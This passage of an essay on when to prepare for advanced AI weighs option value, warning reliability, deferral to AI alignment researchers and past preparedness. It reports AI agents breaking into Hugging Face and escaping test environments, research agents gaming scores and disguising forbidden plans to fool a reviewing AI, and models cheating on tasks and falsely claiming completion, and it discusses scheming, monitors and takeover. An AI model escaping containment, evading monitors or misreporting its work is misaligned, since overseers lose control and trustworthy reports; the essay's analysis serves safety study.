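*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives AI examples of the late half of the dilemma, in which control becomes harder with time. The draft treaty would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and monitor smaller ones. Inspectors could enforce this today because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread, supply chains will become less concentrated and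 AI will speed up its own development, any of which could make the treaty harder to enforce. Nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system, which is the early half of the dilemma, so the draft sets cautious limits and lets the parties change them.

Economists have a precise account of when delay is valuable. In a 1974 paper on protecting the environment, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that someone could either develop or leave wild. Development is irreversible, but wild land can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This benefit, the option value of waiting, exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

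The numbers in this example are invented. A company can release a powerful AI system today. There is a 95% chance that it is safe, which would be worth 10, and a 5% chance that it causes permanent damage worth −100. The expected value of releasing it today is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, and the delay would reduce the value of a safe system to 9, waiting is better, with an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. But if the company could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 10, releasing it today would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, which is better than waiting.

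Option value favours postponing whichever step is hardest to undo. Supporters of waiting can use the same reasoning, because money spent on unnecessary research can't be recovered, but that permanent loss is small compared with the one an uncontrollable superintelligence would cause. So option value is a reason to delay building or releasing dangerous systems, but it is a reason to delay preparing for them only if there will still be time to prepare later.

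### How reliable a warning has to be

Whether there will be time to fix a problem after it appears depends largely on warnings, and a short calculation shows how reliable they must be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI has a serious hidden problem. If it does and nobody prepares, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs 100. Preparation costs 2 and reduces that chance to 25%.

Preparing now has an expected loss of 2 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = 9.5.

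People who wait pay the 2 only if the problem exists and a warning comes in time, which has chance *q*. With a warning, their loss is 2 + 25 = 27 on average, and without one it is 50. Their expected loss is therefore

0.3 × [27*q* + 50(1 − *q*)] = 15 − 6.9*q*.

If a timely warning is certain, this comes to 8.1, which is better than preparing now, because people save the cost whenever the problem turns out not to exist. If a warning is impossible, it comes to 15. Waiting is better only if *q* is above about 80%. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the problem is:

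| Chance that the problem exists | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (waiting always wins) |
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |

Hanson's advice is therefore correct for many unlikely problems. At a probability of 5%, preparing now costs 3.25 on average and waiting costs at most 2.5, so preparing for every imaginable danger would be wasteful. The advice is risky for a problem that informed people consider quite likely.

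The calculation assumes that preparation works equally well early and late. If seeing the real problem makes the work better, so that late preparation reduces the 50% to 15%, waiting is better whenever *q* is above 56%. If people have to rush, and late preparation reduces it only to 40%, waiting is worse even when a warning is certain. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Dai is about which case is closer to the truth.

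People can also make warnings more reliable. Suppose *q* is 50%, so waiting costs 11.55. If spending 0.2 on inspections and incident reports raised *q* to 90%, waiting would cost 8.99 including that spending, slightly less than preparing now. Hanson's small group of watchers and his tracking system could therefore save many times what they cost, but somebody has to set them up before the problem appears.

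### Too early or too late

A related argument makes it look as though the right moment never comes:

1. Advanced AI is either far off or near.
2. If it is far off, people know too little to prepare for it.
3. If it is near, there is no time to finish anything useful.
4. So there is no point in starting.

This argument works only if people know too little to prepare until they no longer have time to. That can be true of a single project. If a study takes eight years, and researchers can only define its subject five years before they need the answer, they won't finish in time. It is much less plausible for every project, because projects differ in how long they take and how much they depend on details of future systems.

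The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), sorted work by these differences. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early researchers may choose the wrong problem or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

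Other work is worth more when it comes early. Changing a bad strategy, training people and improving an organisation all save more effort the sooner they happen. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later by attracting more people. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra staff cannot shorten it by much. Ord was least sure of this last point, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

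His advice was to spend the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and growth, and to leave most technical research until later. He accepted that some work comes too early, but not that all of it does. But his advice relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and people who followed it strictly would have had few technical results to use if AI had come sooner.

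In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Early arrival seemed much less likely, but it would leave less time for safety work. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. One more researcher therefore raises that chance ten times as much for a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years as for one that will receive 1,000.

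In his first model, the value of work on early scenarios compared with later ones is the product of three ratios. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took the middle ones:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival.
- Work on early scenarios was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what those scenarios would need.
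- Later scenarios would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour of work aimed at the unlikely early scenario did about three times as much good as an hour aimed at later ones. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, which reduces the advantage of starting on the more urgent problem. It gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, slightly favouring later scenarios. The inputs are guesses, and the first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimates and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work deserved attention and that people might be neglecting the early scenarios. His early period runs until 2035, and after the results of 2026 few people would call the arrival of advanced AI by then a remote possibility.

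He also noticed a reason people avoid such work. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, those who prepare for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100. Hanson similarly worries that if people raise the alarm too early, nobody may believe them when the danger is real. He thinks this has happened to enthusiasts for space colonies. These concerns are a good reason to state probabilities carefully, but they don't justify ignoring small ones.

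A mathematical model also tests Hanson's advice to invest the money and spend it later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single donor who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and wants the best chance of a good outcome. Unspent money earns a return. Spending buys research and influence over developers, with diminishing returns, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer found that the donor should spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year, while actual donors were spending at most 3%.

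The best rate of spending depends on when AI is likely to arrive. With a middle estimate of 2030, the optimal rate in the model is about 25% a year if success is easy and 35% if it is hard. With a middle estimate of 2050, it is about 15% if success is easy and only about 5% if it is hard, because a donor who needs a lot of preparation and has plenty of time does better to let the money grow first. So saving is sometimes right, but even the lowest of these rates is higher than the rate at which donors actually spent.

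Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a period just before AI arrives in which the donor knows the date and can spend quickly. A six-month alarm makes the donor's results 36% better, and a one-year alarm makes them 56% better. With an alarm, the donor in the model does best by spending more in the early years too, rather than saving more for the alarm. The exact figures reflect Cook and Corlouer's own guesses, and they say the model handles research by other people poorly. The model also omits some risks of saving. They named the FTX Foundation as an important source of money, and less than three weeks later the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and the foundation collapsed with it.

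In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that because nobody knows when AI will transform the world, people should plan for a wide range of dates. He gives an 80% chance that it will happen between 3 and 100 years from now, with 2038 as his middle estimate. He says that waiting for the experts to agree will not work, because the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are under way. He compares officials who pick the date they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. In an interview that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said one common mistake is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

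In his essay, which the research organisation Forethought also published, Ord responds to the claim that it is already too late for slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, but that could still be more than the next-best option offers. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

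What people consider a long or short time until advanced AI has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that people with long timelines used to see no sign of human-level AI within 30 years, so they thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Many people with long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years, which those who wanted to start early used to consider a short time. Anyone who used to say it was too early to prepare and now says it is too late should be able to name a year in between when it would have made sense to start.

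### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The immediate consequences were limited, so the incident was the kind of failure the case for waiting relies on, one that people can survive and learn from. How well people used that chance to learn is evidence about the other steps of the argument.

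Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and that it did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation. No law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. California and New York require reports only of incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, and that the final version did not because of lobbying by OpenAI and others.

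OpenAI also took time to understand the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw it mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The diagnosis affects the fix, because closing a gap in a network doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for another.

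In the earlier calculation, *q* therefore depends on someone noticing the problem, understanding it and acting before it is too late. If each of these steps has a 90% chance, the chance of all three is 73%, below the 80% that would justify waiting in the example.

OpenAI moved fairly quickly once the incident was public. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reported that the company was strengthening its safeguards by 19 August, and a week later OpenAI published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said that it trained models without live internet access, monitored all activity by its most capable research models and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. These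 are substantial changes for four months, and they support Decker's view that a real failure focuses effort on the right details.

On 1 September, six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated "Critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. On 20 September, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. Someone who favours fixing problems as they appear can fairly point out that this time monitors caught the model and the company paused its work. But the repairs made since July had not prevented another model from getting out.

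Lessons from a plane crash stay useful because next year's airliner will behave much like this year's, an advantage that AI lacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes moving some of the safety work ahead of the training, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It adds that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

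Politicians responded within days by proposing new laws. On 23 July members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 1 October two senators proposed making developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Bills have no legal force until they pass, however, so a state that wanted to act sooner had to use existing law. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

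The break-in may not have been what most moved Congress. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that senators from both parties were drafting a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in protest. If so, someone who had thought about the danger beforehand did as much to warn Congress as the failure did.

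The response also relied on earlier preparation. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception. OpenAI could call on such groups at short notice because people had founded them and trained their staff years before.

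OpenAI did not need an accident to discover much of what it changed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for the company as a contractor, told Booth that software barriers like the ones it was using are "notoriously insecure", and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. In June, OpenAI could have monitored its test runs and tightened their access to outside services. It learned something from the break-in about how its models behave under pressure, but the main effect on those two precautions was to make them more urgent.

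## The argument that future AI systems will do the work better

Someone who doubts that warnings will come in time may still want to wait, because AI systems keep improving. If they will soon do research faster and more cheaply than people, much of the work people do today may be wasted. Deferral means deliberately leaving a task to later people or AI systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the argument that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over anyway and an aligned one will solve the other problems. Some people go further and would leave alignment to AI as well.

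MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument is right about some tasks. If AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today will help patients only until that AI arrives, after which the chemist's results will be a tiny part of the total. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. They would still like a few people to build expertise in both, in case these technologies affect other problems.

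### Tasks that cannot wait for superintelligence

Some dangers will arrive before any AI that can deal with them. A president or the head of an AI company could use systems of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. A later, more capable AI could not restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI seizing power for itself, because AI systems can take over more easily with the help of powerful humans. AI may also distort public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it. People can sometimes postpone a problem. For example, governments could agree for now not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, which would leave time to ask better AI systems how to govern such settlement.

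In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes before the problem itself. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they build later. Precedents in space law can also last a long time, as the last significant international agreement on outer space stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Treaties and appointments also take time that AI may not be able to shorten. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office years before, and what they know about AI will depend on what they learned beforehand. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord gave an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up bombers, and someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, in view of the other side's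 spy planes. An AI system might think of that in seconds, but the governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already paid for, and that took years of politics.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. Suppose also that extra power matters less the more a country already has, so that each country values a share of power at 100 times the square root of that share. With these invented numbers, both countries could gain by agreeing in advance to split power 80 to 20.

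| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race, before the result is known | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Agreed split | 89 | 45 |
| Race, after the United States has won | 100 | 0 |

Both countries prefer the split before the race, but afterwards the United States has no reason to agree to it, because it would lose 11 by doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about politics within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but the people who stand to gain will resist limits more as their chances improve. The weak point of any such deal is enforcement, because a country with superintelligence might break its promise. The agreement would achieve little without some way to hold the winner to it, and devising one is also work to do early.

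People's choices today can also affect when help from AI arrives, what it is like, and who receives it. People can bring it forward by, for instance, collecting the data that a useful system will need or changing purchasing rules that would stop a ministry from using it, and even a few months could matter in a period of very fast progress. They can influence whether an AI adviser serves a politician's narrow interests or refuses to, and whether it flatters its users or challenges them. They can also influence whether the help goes to a few company heads or to the public.

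An aligned superintelligence therefore might not solve the other problems, since that depends on who can use it and what they ask for.

### What a year of early work is worth

For tasks that AI will speed up, the value of starting early depends on how fast the tools improve. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out a simple case in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a fixed budget and a long calculation can then finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer.

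Suppose a job would take 60 months at today's speed. Someone who waits *s* months, buys a computer and keeps it until the job is done will finish in month

*s* + 60 × 2^(−*s*/18).

The best wait is about 22 months. The calculation then takes 26 months, so it finishes in month 48, a year earlier than if it had started immediately on today's machine. Gottbrath and colleagues also show that waiting never helps with a job that would take less than 26 months now.

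This result assumes that whoever starts today is stuck with today's computer. A research team can usually adopt better tools as they appear. If it upgrades continuously, its speed at month *t* is 2^(*t*/18), and adding this up gives the work it has done by month *T*:

26 × (2^(*T*/18) − 1).

The team finishes when this reaches 60, in month 31. A team that starts a year late but also upgrades throughout finishes in month 35.

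| Plan | Month in which the job is finished |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 60 |
| Wait 22 months, then start and keep the tools of that date | 48 |
| Start in a year and upgrade throughout | 35 |
| Start now and upgrade throughout | 31 |

A year of early work therefore saves about four months, because the team does about a quarter of the job in that year and could do the same work in roughly four months with the tools available near the end. Supporters of deferral are right that early work loses much of its value, but in this example it keeps about a third. Early work is worth less when the job is much larger. If the job would take 600 months at today's speed, a year's head start saves less than three weeks. The chemist searching by hand is in this position.

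Early work is worth more if some steps take the same time whatever the tools. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and ratify, starting a year late means finishing a year late. Ord suggests that gaining work experience may also take a fixed amount of time. He compares a superintelligent system straight out of a data centre to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He told Wiblin that learning to perform at a senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the post. Many copies of the system could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

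Saving a few months can also be decisive when there is a deadline. The team that starts now finishes in month 31, and the team that waits finishes in month 35. If a dangerous system arrives in month 33, only the first team finishes in time. If it arrives in month 20, neither does, and if it arrives in month 60, both do. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next five years, the chance that it falls between the two finishing dates is about 7%. If finishing in time decided between the good outcome and the bad one, the year of early work would be worth $70 billion to the country with $1 trillion at stake, even though better tools could later have done the same work in four months.

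### Leaving alignment to AI

The most ambitious kind of deferral would leave alignment research itself to AI. In 2025, as part of the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described in detail how this could work. He proposes that people first aim for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product".

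Carlsmith's main reason is that building AI systems that can do alignment research should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the research and weaker systems probably could too. Even if people could not align a superintelligence unaided, they might still be able to build these AI researchers and align one with their help. Carlsmith points out that most people already expect AI to help develop more capable AI, and don't expect human programmers to write a superintelligence by themselves. If AI speeds up that development while safety work still depends on a small number of people, they will probably run out of time.

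Someone still has to know whether the AI's research is any good. Carlsmith says you can judge a piece of work by examining it or by examining whoever produced it. For example, a reader unsure about a physics textbook could check the equations or find out whether the authors are honest and competent. Both can be hard with AI, because people can't easily check work at the limit of their own understanding, and they have less evidence about an AI's motives than about a colleague's.

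Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on the type of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where people need judgement to interpret the results but can run further experiments to check. People have a good record with both, but a much weaker one with what he calls conceptual research, such as arguing that an overall safety strategy will work, where people can check an answer only by thinking and arguing about it. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use large amounts of it to find better ways of checking the rest.

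An AI that secretly wanted power could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do this work may not want power, and that experiments may detect it if they do. As a last resort, people could use an untrustworthy AI for tasks whose results they can check very thoroughly, but he thinks they should do this only for a short time, if at all.

His plan gives little support for doing nothing now. It requires data on what good alignment research looks like, a lot of practical work to adapt AI to the task, and enough time to use the AI researchers once they exist. He still considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important.

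### When honest AI researchers could still mislead

The research could go badly wrong even if the AI has no hidden aims. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the research could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, and people decide whether to release the new one by estimating how likely it is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

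That estimate requires judgements that people tend to get wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Training makes this harder. If developers reward an AI for research that human judges approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice but not the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test", from which the model under test could work out that it is being tested.

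Reviewers can also make mistakes when they combine evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose the same AI designed all the tests, and there is a 10% chance that one shared mistake makes all five useless. The model's overall chance of passing each test can still be 20%, but its chance of passing all five is now about 1 in 10. A reviewer who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

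Human researchers share blind spots too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Physics could recover from that mistake because it did no great harm. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake that leads someone to release a system that can take over. Bowkis and colleagues don't rule out using AI for alignment research, but they want people to find out first how to train AI to do well on tasks that humans can't reliably judge, which they describe as an open problem.

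### Experiments with automated researchers

Two experiments in 2026 show how much alignment research AI can already do when success is easy to measure. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents study how a strong model can learn from a weak one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as if all the labels had been right. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are.

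Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, closed 97% of the gap in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, which cost about $18,000 in total. They did much better when the humans gave each agent a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon all tried similar things.

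Their results did not always carry over to other tasks and models. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, some changed a single answer, submitted everything again and worked out from the new score whether the change was correct. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. The cheating was easy to detect in a small experiment with known answers, but would be harder in research where nobody knows the answer.

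Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known faults in AI models, added a comparison with human experts in August. They gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose training methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the humans received $150. Giving the agents a human proposal as a starting point did not improve their results.

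The comparison favours the agents because they could try repeatedly, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

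They also tested, on a small scale, whether one generation of AI could align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so Sonnet 5 did not start from scratch.

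Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that agents that try harder to avoid detection could be a bigger problem.

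Both experiments are good evidence for leaving some alignment work to AI, especially the search for better training methods. A person who spends next year tuning such methods by hand may be in the chemist's position. But the experiments worked because people had already built tests for the faults. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is new or very rare, and that the most serious faults may appear only in tasks that last for days. Building tests for such faults early makes later AI labour more useful.

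### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for deferral is stronger if AI researchers are improving quickly, but rapid progress also brings the deadline closer. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

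Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on METR's main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

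Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

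Fast progress on benchmarks also doesn't mean that AI can do a whole research job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

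Whether alignment can be left to AI depends largely on whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of more capable systems. Suppose that without AI's help, dangerous systems would arrive in 48 months and the necessary alignment research would take 36. If AI doubles the speed of both, the research takes 18 months and the systems arrive in 24, so the research still finishes first. But if AI doubles the speed of development and makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, the research takes about 28 months and finishes about four months too late.

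METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, which are more common in developing capable systems than in aligning them. Chen and colleagues likewise fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Faster AI progress is therefore a reason to leave more of the measurable work to AI and for people to start earlier on the work that AI speeds up least.

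### Leaving moral questions to wiser machines

Deferral also has a moral version, which holds that a wiser AI should decide what the future will be like. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for what he calls succession from humanity to AI. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he said people should prepare for it but not fear it. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could decide on a different course, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

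These are mainly reasons to expect that AI will end up in charge. To conclude that nobody should try to shape its values, someone has to add a moral claim, and the result can be another either-way argument:

1. People's present values are either right or wrong.
2. If they are right, a much more intelligent AI will arrive at them by itself.
3. If they are wrong, training AI to share them will only hold it back.
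4. So people should not try to shape the values of AI.

The argument is strongest in its third step. People in the past confidently held moral views that now seem terrible, such as that slavery was acceptable, and today's views probably contain serious mistakes too. A machine that preserved the values of 1800 forever would have been a disaster. Defenders can add that AI should be compared with the politicians and company heads who would otherwise decide, not with an ideal philosopher. An AI that was more honest and better informed than those leaders might well make better choices.

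The second step is much weaker. It requires that intelligence both lets AI discover what is good and makes it care about what is good. If there are moral facts, a very intelligent system may be better at discovering them, and many human moral mistakes rested on false beliefs that better information could correct. But understanding what is good is different from wanting it. A skilled fraudster may understand exactly how much his victims will suffer and still defraud them. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it doesn't show that a very intelligent AI is likely to have bad values, but it does mean that nobody can infer good values from intelligence alone.

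Current systems give no sign that good behaviour comes automatically with ability. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible programming tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. Both models can explain why cheating and lying are wrong. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of one model and found that training makes a large difference to behaviour at the same level of ability. A defender of succession could answer that far more intelligent systems will be different, and nobody can rule that out. But the defender would need a reason to expect it, and the whole future would depend on that reason being right.

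The argument also treats "the wiser AI" as if there were only one. Two equally intelligent systems could have different values if their developers chose different data and rewarded different behaviour. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about AI advisers, one of which might help a politician stay in power while another refused. If the two disagree, people who have been told to defer to the wiser AI still don't know which to follow.

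Developers can't avoid shaping an AI system, because training it requires them to decide what to reward. If they ignore its values, those values will depend on whatever made the system useful to customers or armies, and will be no more likely to be right than values chosen deliberately. The argument's two scenarios also leave out a third, in which a system acts well if people train it carefully and badly if they don't.

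Sutton's hope that people will regard AI as their offspring fits this reply better than the conclusion. Parents can accept that their children will one day make their own decisions, and may even hope they will be wiser, but they still try to bring them up well. Someone who thinks present values are full of mistakes has good reason to want AI that can question those values and explain its objections, and to oppose making any set of values permanent. But moral reasoning is conceptual work in Carlsmith's sense, the kind that people find hardest to check. An AI that is better at moral argument than any person could persuade people of a mistake as easily as correct one, so they would need good grounds for trusting it before they let it decide.

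## What past preparation for bombing, computer failure and pandemics achieved

Earlier dangers offer a test of the claim that preparing for AI changes nothing or isn't worth the effort. The record is hard to read, because successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. In the 1980s scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and would cause skin cancer, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out. A critic later cited those warnings as exaggerated, since the disaster never came. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that the treaty helped prevent it. He writes that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards, which others call the preparedness paradox.

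A quiet outcome is therefore weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is imaginary, and that if it is real, preparation has a 90% chance of preventing any visible harm. If nothing happens, their estimate that it was imaginary should rise only to 53%. But the paradox also makes it easy to excuse waste. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* compares this to selling tiger repellent in New York City and citing the absence of tigers as evidence that it works.

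Supporters of preparation cite the radar stations of 1940, opponents cite the millennium bug, and hardly anyone mentions the many ordinary precautions in between. A few famous cases can't show how often preparation works, but they can show whether it worked in a particular case if there is something to compare it with, such as a country that did less or an attack that the defences could not meet.

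### The bomber that would always get through

On 10 November 1932, eight years before the air raids in which Dummett set his argument about shelters, Stanley Baldwin gave the first half of that argument official support. Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then the second most senior member of the British government, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. "The bomber will always get through," he said in *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932). He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of the defence would contain between ten and several hundred cubic miles of air, often full of cloud, and no country could afford enough fighters to search it.

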